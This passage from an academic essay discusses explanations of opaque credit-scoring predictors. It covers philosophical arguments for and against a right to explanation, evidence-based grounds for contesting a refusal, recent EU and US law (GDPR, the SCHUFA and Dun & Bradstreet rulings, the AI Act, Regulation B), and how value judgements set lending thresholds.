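A fair test has to measure understanding separately from reliance. A lender could randomly give half its loan officers the best explanations available, let them practise, and ask all the officers to predict the predictor's scores for new files. If the explanations improved understanding, the officers who had them would do much better, say 90% right instead of 60%. All the officers would then decide on old applications whose outcomes the lender knows, including a good number that the predictor got wrong for reasons an attentive officer could recognise. The result would count against Buijsman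 if the officers with explanations clearly understood the predictor better but still followed its wrong scores as often as the others, in a trial large enough to detect a modest difference. If they followed fewer wrong scores without rejecting more right ones, Buijsman's reading would have the direct support it now lacks. Until someone runs such a trial, a lender has to choose among the explanations it can get, and the existing experiments are relevant to that choice even if Buijsman is right about them.

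## What is owed to the person decided about

Suppose the lender had a predictor that never made a mistake, so that everyone it refused would have defaulted. Explanations could not make its decisions more accurate. Our applicant could still complain that she did not know why the lender had refused her, could not plan for a better answer next time and had no say in the rules. Several philosophers think such complaints give her a claim to an explanation, whether or not explanations improve the results. Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, point out that researchers have paid much less attention to why people should get explanations than to what explanations are and how to build them.

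### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He cannot contest the case, and he could not have avoided it by obeying the rules, because he does not know them. Real institutions can put people in a similar position. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers, and the teachers it fired could find nobody to explain why.

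K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. It includes having some influence on the rules (representation), being able to plan around them (agency), and being able to get mistakes and unfairness corrected (accountability). Her argument that this gives people a right to explanation has four premises:

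Premise 1: People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution has power over them that they cannot reasonably avoid.

Premise 2: Opaque rules and predictors threaten this interest.

Premise 3: Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.

Premise 4: Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Conclusion: People have a right to explanations from such institutions.

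If the predictor never made mistakes, accountability would matter less, though an accurate rule can still be unfair. Representation and agency would matter just as much, so the argument does not depend on bad outcomes.

The explanations Vredenburgh has in mind differ from those SHAP and LIME produce. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it. A causal explanation describes what generally leads people to the outcome the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan, not how the predictor arrived at a particular score. The lender might tell our applicant that it gives lower scores to people whose debts are high relative to their income, because one unexpected bill can make them miss a payment. It might add that people who pay down their debts tend to become more reliable borrowers.

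One objection to the third premise is that evidence of wrongdoing would do just as well and be less burdensome to provide. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, though he was qualified. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Without a lawyer in the family, most people would not have known what to make of the same evidence. Similarly, an applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score cannot tell whether that is objectionable until someone explains what the score is supposed to show about her.

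One objection to the fourth premise is that a simple explanation may be too crude to help, a detailed one may be too hard to understand, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes explaining the general rules and giving people free help from experts, much as caseworkers help people who claim benefits. General rules can be surprisingly useful. For example, the Australian government sent out many mistaken debt notices because its program assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with seasonal work could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases.

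This would not help our applicant if the general rule misdescribed her case. Vredenburgh accepts that some predictors allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations. She thinks the right prohibits using such a predictor to distribute serious harms, or things people are entitled to, if it leaves them no chance to learn how to satisfy its rules. If it distributes other benefits, an abstract explanation can be enough. She treats credit as an entitlement, at least for this purpose, so the stricter standard applies to our lender.

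*Algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Bjerring and Mainz, 2024) examines a common restriction, that the right to an explanation does not apply when the stakes are low. Behm's case shows one difficulty with this restriction. No single rejection for a low-skill job was a disaster, but together the rejections kept him out of work.

### Autonomy and power

Bram Vaassen bases the need for explanation on autonomy. As Buijsman reports his view, people need explanations to keep the ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. The reasoning can be filled in like this:

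Premise 1: Autonomous people can shape their lives according to their own goals.

Premise 2: To do that, they need to know how their choices affect important decisions about them.

Premise 3: Opaque predictors prevent them from knowing this.

Conclusion: Opaque predictors reduce people's autonomy when institutions use them for important decisions, even if every decision is correct.

The second premise seems too strong. House prices and the job market affect our applicant's plans as much as the lender does, and nobody can tell her how they will move. This makes planning harder, but she is still an autonomous person. The third premise is doubtful too, because the lender can run the predictor again with smaller debts to find out what score she would get.

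Even a faithful explanation may not help her plan, since the lender could retrain the predictor before she next applies. A promise would be more useful. If the lender committed to approving her once her debts fell to 8,000 euros, provided nothing else in her file got worse, she could plan on that without understanding the predictor.

Seth Lazar's argument suggests why the lender is different from the housing market. The lender has power over her, and on Lazar's view those who hold power have to answer for how they use it. His argument, again as Buijsman describes it, comes to this:

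Premise 1: Power over others is legitimate only if the right people exercise it by proper procedures, however good the results.

Premise 2: AI systems create new power over people and strengthen existing power.

Premise 3: People need explanations to keep this power in check.

Those who exercise power through AI systems owe explanations, even if the systems are used for the common good and produce the best possible results.

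The first premise is plausible for governments, since a dictator who ruled wisely would still have no right to rule. It applies less clearly to one lender among many, because an applicant who dislikes that lender's methods can go to another. If every lender bought the same predictor, the argument would be much stronger.

The third premise supports some kinds of explanation better than others. To judge whether an institution uses its power properly, the public needs to know who authorised the system, what it is for, how often it is wrong about different groups of people, and how to appeal. None of this requires explaining why our applicant scored 0.62. Gillis and Simons similarly argue that justification should guide the governance of algorithmic decisions, with more attention to holding whole systems accountable and less to technical explanations for individuals. Buijsman replies that information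 about a whole system lets people protest against it but does little for someone challenging a single decision.

### Is there a right at all?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public institutions must give reasons everyone could accept, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They conclude that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

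An explanation is superfluous if an applicant can spot a wrong entry by looking at her file. It may be impossible if she wants to know how a billion weights produced her score. If she suspects discrimination, she would probably learn more by comparing refusals across groups. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one.

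The argument from rarity is not very convincing. A right of appeal would be worth having even if courts seldom made mistakes, since nobody knows in advance whose case will go wrong. Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of policy. This objection does not apply to Vredenburgh, whose argument covers any opaque bureaucracy, including the court in Kafka's *The Trial*.

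The objection that explanations are not the best means is more serious, because if it is right, her third premise is false. It is persuasive against a right to feature scores or to an account of a network's internal calculations, but much weaker against a right to be told the rule and the reasons for it. Our applicant could not learn from a file and an error rate why the lender thinks her debts matter.

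### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Scott Robbins agrees that people can be owed explanations, but he thinks the requirement applies to the decision, not to the person or machine that makes it, and that many writers get this wrong. A lender that refuses someone a loan owes them an explanation whether the refusal came from a neural network, a scorecard or a loan officer, but it owes nobody an explanation for using an opaque predictor to sort its post.

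This seems right, but a difficulty remains when a decision is automatic. The lender can tell our applicant that she scored 0.62 and needed 0.70, which explains the decision in one sense. She will then ask why a score of 0.62 is a reason to refuse *her*, and to answer that the lender has to go back to explaining the predictor.

*Justifiability and AI* presents its proposal as a way of doing what Robbins suggests. The proposal relies on a distinction between motivating reasons, which actually move somebody to act, and normative reasons, which really count in favour of the action. Suppose a loan officer refuses our applicant because he dislikes her accent, although her debts would have been a good reason to refuse her. Her debts might justify the refusal, but they do not explain it, because he acted on his dislike of her accent.

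*Justifiability and AI* argues that a good explanation must give motivating reasons, which LIME and SHAP cannot do, while a justification needs only normative reasons, which people can provide without understanding the predictor. On this view, people can trust a predictor if it is reliable and its use is justifiable. The paper compares this to American appeals courts, which check a trial judge's decision for legal errors and sound reasons without asking what actually motivated the judge. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that justifiable algorithms do more than transparent ones to help people avoid bad outcomes and challenge decisions.

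*Justifiability and AI* argues that understanding a system is not enough reason to trust it. Its example is a simple, transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this system would trust it less. The example also shows why justification is not enough. If the system were opaque, the hospital could defend most of its decisions with good reasons, such as blood group and waiting time, and patients with red cars would never learn what had counted against them. Appeals courts also give some weight to motives. If it emerged that someone had bribed the trial judge, an appeals court would overturn the judgment even if the reasons given in it were good.

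A justification therefore has to fit what the predictor does. Our applicant's recorded debts are 40% of her income, and the lender might say this is too much. If the lender approves many other people with the same income and debts, that reason does not distinguish her from them, however sensible it sounds. Zerilli similarly required explanations to track the system's behaviour.

With that condition, a justification is close to what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which states the rule and the reasons it is appropriate. She also thinks accountability does not usually require the motives behind a particular decision, because unfairness is easier to detect in the pattern of many decisions. The two sides seem to disagree less about what the lender should tell our applicant than about whether to call it an explanation.

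### Recourse and contestation

Our applicant can respond to a refusal with recourse, which means changing her situation to get a different decision next time, or with contestation, which means challenging the decision as mistaken to get it reversed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that advocates expect explanations to help with both, by letting people navigate the rules and recognise when they should object.

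The same statement can lead to either. If the lender tells our applicant that debts of 8,000 euros would have given her a score of 0.71, and she really owes 12,000, she can pay off 4,000 and apply again. But if she owes only 8,000 and the lender recorded 12,000 by mistake, paying off 4,000 would mean paying half of her actual debt to make up for the lender's error.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, observe that researchers have studied recourse in depth and largely neglected contestation, partly because nobody had defined it precisely. They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. For a lender, their definitions amount to this:

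- A decision is *normatively correct* if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.
- A decision is *epistemically correct* if the lender approves the applicant exactly when the true probability of repayment, for people with her recorded kinds of facts, is above the threshold.
- The *actual decision* depends on the predictor's estimate of that probability and on the facts in the lender's file, either of which may be wrong.

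A decision is "normatively correct" here if it fits the lender's aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not it is morally right. Decisions are often correct in only one of the two senses. If a hundred refused applicants each really have a 62% chance of repaying, all hundred refusals are epistemically correct, but about 62 of them are normatively incorrect. Our applicant cannot prove today that she would repay, so she usually has to show that the refusal was epistemically incorrect, or that it would be if the lender considered more evidence.

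### Why explanations show only that an error is nearby

An explanation that conflicts with common sense can reveal that a model is flawed, as people often hope, without showing which decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deliberately overgrown decision tree using a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused one person a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money raised this person's chances. Something is clearly wrong with the tree, which classified about 68% of test cases correctly, when approving everyone would have been correct about 70% of the time. But the mistake could be either the refusal of the smaller loan or the approval of the larger one.

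Their proofs generalize the problem. Each combines an explanation with a rule of thumb and assumes that the rule is correct. To show how little follows from these, they use an artificial case in which each applicant has a single number *x* between 0 and 1, equal to their true probability of repayment. The lender approves applicants who score above 0.5. Its faulty predictor gives a score of 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

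An applicant with an *x* of 0.20 gets a score of 0.40 and is refused. A counterfactual explanation might show that an *x* of 0.26 would have given a score of 0.52 and an approval. The two cases are so similar that they should get the same decision, so one of the decisions must be wrong. The refused applicant has correctly found a mistake, but the mistake is approving someone at 0.26, who has only a 26% chance of repaying.

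LIME reveals even less. For someone with an *x* of 0.60, it would correctly report that a higher *x* lowers the predictor's score, though a higher *x* should raise it. The predictor's scores are therefore wrong in this region. Yet this person scores 0.80 and rightly gets the loan, and the decisions for everyone nearby are also right.

Anchors, another explanation method, looks for conditions sufficient to keep the decision the same for similar files. It might show that the predictor refuses nearly everyone like our applicant whose debts exceed 10,000 euros. She can compare this with her own rule, for example that anyone with a permanent job and no missed payments should get the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a conflict between the two again shows only that the predictor is wrong about some similar file. But in their example, the rule of thumb doesn't cover the person's own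 case. If a correct rule covers our applicant and requires approval, the refusal is wrong, but she can infer that from the rule and the refusal without the Anchors explanation.

### Three grounds for reversing the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. Our applicant has some of each:

| Ground | Her evidence | What she needs from the lender |
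|---|---|---|
| Incorrect facts | She owed 8,000 euros, not the recorded 12,000 | Her file, and a new score with the right figure |
| Predictive multiplicity | Five equally good models score her 0.62, 0.66, 0.71, 0.73 and 0.75 | The scores from the other four models |
| Overruling evidence | A signed job contract that the predictor never saw | Someone with the authority to consider it |

The wrong debt figure is her strongest ground for contesting the refusal. Once she proves what she owed, the lender can run the predictor again, get 0.71 and approve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues assume here that the predictor makes the right decision when the facts are right. The assumption is strong, but the lender can hardly reject it, because it used the same predictor to refuse her.

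Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models give different results for the same person. Suppose that the debts of 12,000 were correct. The lender trained five models in the same way on the same data, but with different random choices, and they performed equally well on cases held back from training. It happened to use the one that gave her 0.62. At a threshold of 0.70, the lender would refuse her using that model or one of the others, and approve her using any of the remaining three.

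If approving her is epistemically correct, two of the five models are wrong about her, and if refusing her is correct, three are. A lender that picks a model at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of making the wrong decision about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this bound for the whole range of models the lender could have trained, so a sample of five gives only an estimate, which is too low on average. If exactly half of the possible models approved her, the true bound would be 50%, but samples of five would give an average of about 31%.

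The 40% is the chance of an error before the lender picks a model, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. The refusal is wrong only if she should have been approved, and the theorem gives no probability for that. The five scores do not show whether she should have been approved either, because most of the models approve her but their average is 0.694, just below the threshold.

Predictive multiplicity therefore seems a better reason to reconsider the refusal than to reverse it automatically. Giving her the benefit of the doubt would be cheap. A lender that gains 3 euros on a good loan and loses 7 on a bad one would expect to lose about 6 cents by approving her if it believed the average, or 80 cents if it believed the 0.62. But the lender would have to choose the models at random and without looking at her file, because anyone allowed to search for a favourable model could probably find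 one. The theorem also assumes that the recorded facts are right, so the lender should correct the record of her debts and run all five models again before it relies on their disagreement.

The job contract is a different kind of evidence, because it could overturn the refusal even if the file and the predictor were faultless. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. How much the contract should count depends on how common such contracts are among people who repay and people who default. Suppose that, among people who score 0.62, 30% of those who repay and 20% of those who default had a contract like hers. Of every hundred people with that score, about 19 would have a contract and repay, and about 8 would have one and default. Someone with a contract would then have about a 71% chance of repaying, enough for approval.

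The lender probably has no such figures, because it never recorded contracts. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the applicant then has to argue her case and that the result will often be a negotiation. A careful lender would also remember that applicants volunteer good news more readily than bad.

They support this ground with a theorem that more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions if the probabilities are accurate. Their proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for thresholds in general. Suppose every applicant appears to have a 72% chance of repaying, and the lender approves them all. It is wrong about 28 in a hundred. New evidence then splits the applicants into two equal groups, with chances of 69% and 75%. The lender approves the stronger group but refuses the weaker one, because 69% is below its threshold. Per hundred applicants overall,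 it now makes 12.5 mistakes in the stronger group and 34.5 in the weaker one, for a total of 47 instead of 28.

The lender still benefits, because a wrongful refusal costs it less than a default. Using the same amounts as before, more evidence reduces the cost of its mistakes from 196 to 191 euros per hundred applicants. But more evidence can also lead the lender to turn away more people who would have repaid. Our applicant has good reason to want the lender to read her contract, but applicants as a group have less reason to want it to collect everything it can about them.

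### Does she need an explanation of the predictor?

None of these grounds requires an account of how the network calculates a score. She needs to see her file, get new scores and have someone consider her contract. Whether a new score counts as an explanation depends partly on the definition, since for Woodward an answer to a what-if question is at least part of an explanation.

An explanation could still help her find her evidence. If her file has hundreds of entries, a list of those that counted most would show her where to look first. The explanation would not have to be very accurate for this, because a misleading one would only waste some of her time. An explanation meant to prove the refusal wrong would have to meet a much higher standard, which the usual methods do not meet.

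She needs more if she accepts the facts but objects to the rule, as in the earlier example of the student loan. She might also think the lender should not lower people's scores because of where they live. Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections like these aside. Correcting her file would not answer them, and five models trained on the same old loans might all share the fault. To make such an objection, she has to know roughly what the rule is and why the lender considers it reasonable, which is the kind of explanation Vredenburgh defends.

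All of this depends on the lender's cooperation. The applicant cannot train four more models herself, and the lender may object that doing so is expensive or that letting applicants test its predictor would reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that if a decision-maker cannot support people who want to contest its decisions, it is questionable whether those decisions should be automated. They also assume that both sides want loans to go to anyone who would repay them, and leave open who should provide the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict.

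## What the law requires to be explained

European Union law entitles our applicant to some information about how the lender reached its decision, so she does not depend entirely on its cooperation. For years, though, lawyers disagreed about whether that information had to include an explanation of why the lender refused her.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets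 her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, in the preamble, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it contains no such right. Their case was roughly this:

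Premise 1: A recital can guide how courts read the articles, but it cannot create a right.

Premise 2: Article 22 lists the safeguards people must have, and an explanation is not among them.

Premise 3: Article 15 covers only how a system works in general, which an organisation could describe before deciding anything.

Conclusion: People can find out how a system works, but they have no right to learn why it decided as it did about them.

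On this reading, the lender would have to tell our applicant that it scores people on their income and debts, but not that her own debts had kept her below 0.70. The third premise was the weakest, because people can use Article 15 after a decision as well as before it, and it is hard to contest a refusal using only a general description. The EU's highest court eventually reasoned in much the same way.

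### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The first of two important cases concerned a woman identified in court papers as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which facts it had used or how much each had counted. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

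If SCHUFA had decided nothing, it owed OQ no explanation of the logic behind her score, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The judgment did not settle how much SCHUFA could keep secret.

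Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the ruling relies on the German court's description of how banks behave. An agency whose clients often overrule its scores might fall outside the ruling. Our lender calculates its own scores, so the ruling does not directly cover it. If its software refuses everyone below 0.70, Article 22 plainly applies. If a loan officer signs each refusal, the lender can argue that the decision is not *solely* automated.

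That argument should fail if the officer merely signs what the predictor recommends. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) warns that people may follow a computer's advice because it seems rational, or to reduce their own responsibility. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts, and it treated the decisions as automated. But an officer who really considers each file can take the lender outside Article 22, even if the score strongly influences him.

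### Dun & Bradstreet and the ten-euro phone contract

The second case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, it said little except that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

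An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligations. CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

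On 27 February 2025 the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. The reasoning starts from the purpose of the article. People have a right to contest automated decisions, and they cannot use it properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The judgment also describes what the explanation has to be like:

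- It must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data the system used.
- It must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step will not do.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it.
- It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

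The last point describes a counterfactual explanation. In 2017, Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed that organisations could offer such explanations even though, in their view, the GDPR did not require them. Our lender could tell the applicant what she would have scored with smaller debts. Sending her a file with a billion weights would disclose far more but would not satisfy the Court.

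The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful. A lender has not complied if it gives a sensible reason that its predictor did not use. This does not mean the lender has to use an interpretable model, since it can test an opaque one on altered files.

The judgment gives CK less than the expert wanted in one respect. With the formula and a year of other people's scores, she or an adviser could have checked whether the company was telling the truth. Someone who receives a short, intelligible explanation usually has to trust it. The CJEU ruled that the company must explain why its favourable account of her differed from the assessment that led to the refusal. But CK knew of the discrepancy only because the account so obviously contradicted what had happened to her.

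The rule on trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance. An authority that has the formula could also test whether the explanation is true. This is better protection than Loomis had, but it is slow. CK won her first ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later.

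### Three European rights compared

Two newer laws also give people a right to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has applied since 20 November 2026, and Article 86 of the AI Act contains a general right.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing |
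| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision on a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

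The directive is the most useful of the three to our applicant, because it applies whenever automated processing was *involved*. The lender can no longer avoid explaining itself by having a loan officer make the final decision. However, a directive works through national laws, so her position depends on how her country has implemented it. The duty to explain falls on the lender, so a lender that buys its scores from an agency will have to explain an assessment it may not understand. This gives it a strong reason to demand more information from the agency.

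The three rights also differ in what someone has to explain. Article 86 is about the decision, so the lender would presumably have to disclose its threshold of 0.70 as well as her score. The GDPR focuses on the processing of personal data. The threshold is not personal data, but her refusal is hard to explain intelligibly without it.

It is doubtful whether Article 86 helps her, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that credit scoring therefore falls under the directive instead. That is probably right for most purposes, although the words "to the extent that" in the provision leave room for Article 86 to fill any gaps.

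The other reason is timing. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that an amending law passed in July 2026 did not change that date. The amendment did postpone the rules for high-risk systems of the kind listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review names credit assessment among the uses affected. However, the European Union's recital on the delay mentions only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and the right to explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX. On a literal reading, that right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

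But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which is among the postponed parts. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can yet use the Article 86 right against it. A refused applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 by name if they had meant to. Both readings are arguable, so our applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone when she also has the directive and the GDPR.

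### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse an application to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is not enough to tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score, so a lender could not simply tell our applicant that she scored 0.62 and needed 0.70.

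In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, stated that a lender may not use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. That statement was only guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires less than the European court in one way. The lender must name the main factors that counted against the applicant, but it need not explain how or why they did. It can cite "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. The lender must also give the actual reasons, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. If the predictor lowered her score because she applied at two in the morning, the lender would have to say so.

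A scorecard makes the main factors easy to find because it assigns points to each fact. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. An opaque predictor has no such points, so a lender needs a method like SHAP to estimate how much each fact contributed, and the result depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Compared with the average applicant, our applicant's income lowered her score more than her debts did, so income comes first. Suppose that people who just pass typically earn 30,000 euros, as she does, but owe only 8,000. Compared with them, her whole shortfall of 0.09 comes from her debts. The lender could truthfully give her either list, but she would learn only from the second how she differs from people who were approved.

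### Whether technical explanations are enough

Górski argues that explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP do not meet the European duties by themselves. The argument has three steps:

Premise 1: These methods arose to meet the needs of developers, who use them to find faults and improve models.

Premise 2: The law gives consumers explanations so that they can understand a decision and protect their interests.

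Premise 3: Raw output from these methods does not give consumers knowledge they can act on.

The legal right to an explanation must include a right to a justification, meaning an account of the facts, the relevant rules and the reasoning that connects them to the decision.

For the third premise, Górski cites research in which lawyers read texts with the passages that had most influenced a classifier marked, and were unsure what to make of the marking. This is some evidence for the premise, but marked passages in a legal text may be harder to interpret than a statement about someone's debts. The comparison with courts is more persuasive. A judge may ask for an expert's opinion and nearly always follow it, but it would be unacceptable for the judge to explain a judgment only by saying that the expert had decided the case. Similarly, a bank should not be able to explain a refusal to a customer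 just by pointing to a score.

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, compared explanation methods with several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area calls for explanations with different properties and that current methods do not fully satisfy any of them. They were particularly concerned about whether explanations are correct and include a measure of confidence. This concern differs from Górski's, because a clerk can rewrite a confusing chart as a clear letter, but the letter will still be wrong if the chart misdescribes the predictor.

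Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, are more hopeful about some methods. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the AI Act seems to require. LIME got 2 on all three measures of faithfulness and 1 for stability, meaning that similar cases can get quite different explanations. SHAP got 5 on two of the three faithfulness measures and 4 for stability. The team based the ratings on its own judgement of the published research, after starting from ChatGPT's estimates and changing every one. The ratings are only useful for comparing the methods with one another.

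SHAP's high rating should also be treated with caution. The CJEU suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP's numbers can fail to show this.

Counterfactual tools do show it. Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE, the one they examined, the highest mark for including only relevant facts but the lowest for stability. Instability is less serious here than for LIME, because several counterfactuals can all be true. Our applicant might have passed with smaller debts or with a higher income. But the lender can choose which counterfactual to tell her, and might prefer one that draws no attention to a questionable part of its rule.

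The best defence of these methods is that the lender doesn't have to send their output to customers. It can use them to find out what the predictor did, check the answer by running altered files, and have a person write the explanation. Górski accepts this use. Under guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, organisations should also say why the categories of data they use are relevant. The person writing the explanation will have to supply that reason, because no analysis of the predictor will show why, for example, people with high debts are less likely to repay.

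The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which Górski does not discuss, supports the argument against formulas but also rules out a justification that misdescribes what the system did, however well argued it is. Górski suggests that a language model could write the justifications from the applicant's file and the output of explanation tools. He recognises that such models can state falsehoods and proposes supporting them with rules written by experts. The lender would still have to check each letter against the predictor, because a persuasive letter that gave our applicant the wrong reason could leave her worse informed than no letter.

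## What philosophical analysis adds to the ethics of opaque predictors

The lender could send our applicant a letter that satisfies all of these laws, and truthfully tell her that her debts lowered her score, without explaining how it chose the threshold that decided her case. It set the threshold at 0.70, or 7/(7 + 3), because a default on a loan like hers costs it 7,000 euros and a repaid loan earns it 3,000. That calculation includes the profit the lender loses when it refuses someone who would have repaid, but leaves out what the applicant loses.

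If she is refused, she might have to borrow elsewhere and pay 2,000 euros more in interest. If the lender counts that as a harm whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid, refusing her has an expected cost of 0.62 × 2,000, or 1,240 euros, while lending to her has an expected loss of 800 euros. The threshold falls to 7/(7 + 3 + 2), about 0.58, and she gets the loan. But defaulting also hurts borrowers, who may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record. If the lender also counted 3,000 euros for that harm, it would refuse her again.

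| What the lender counts | Threshold | Our applicant at 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own gains and losses | 0.70 | Refused |
| Also 2,000 euros of harm to each good applicant it refuses | 0.58 | Approved |
| Also 3,000 euros of harm to each borrower who defaults | 0.67 | Refused |

The predictor gives the same score in every row, so even someone who understood the network perfectly could not tell from it which row the lender had used, let alone which row the lender ought to use.

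### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science discuss such choices under the name of inductive risk, the risk of acting on a wrong conclusion. How much of it is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that scientists cannot avoid it:

Premise 1: Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.

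Premise 2: Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.

Premise 3: How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Conclusion: Scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

For example, we should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of an ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. It was already widely accepted that values influence which problems scientists study. Rudner's claim was more troubling because it made values part of the reasoning from evidence to conclusion.

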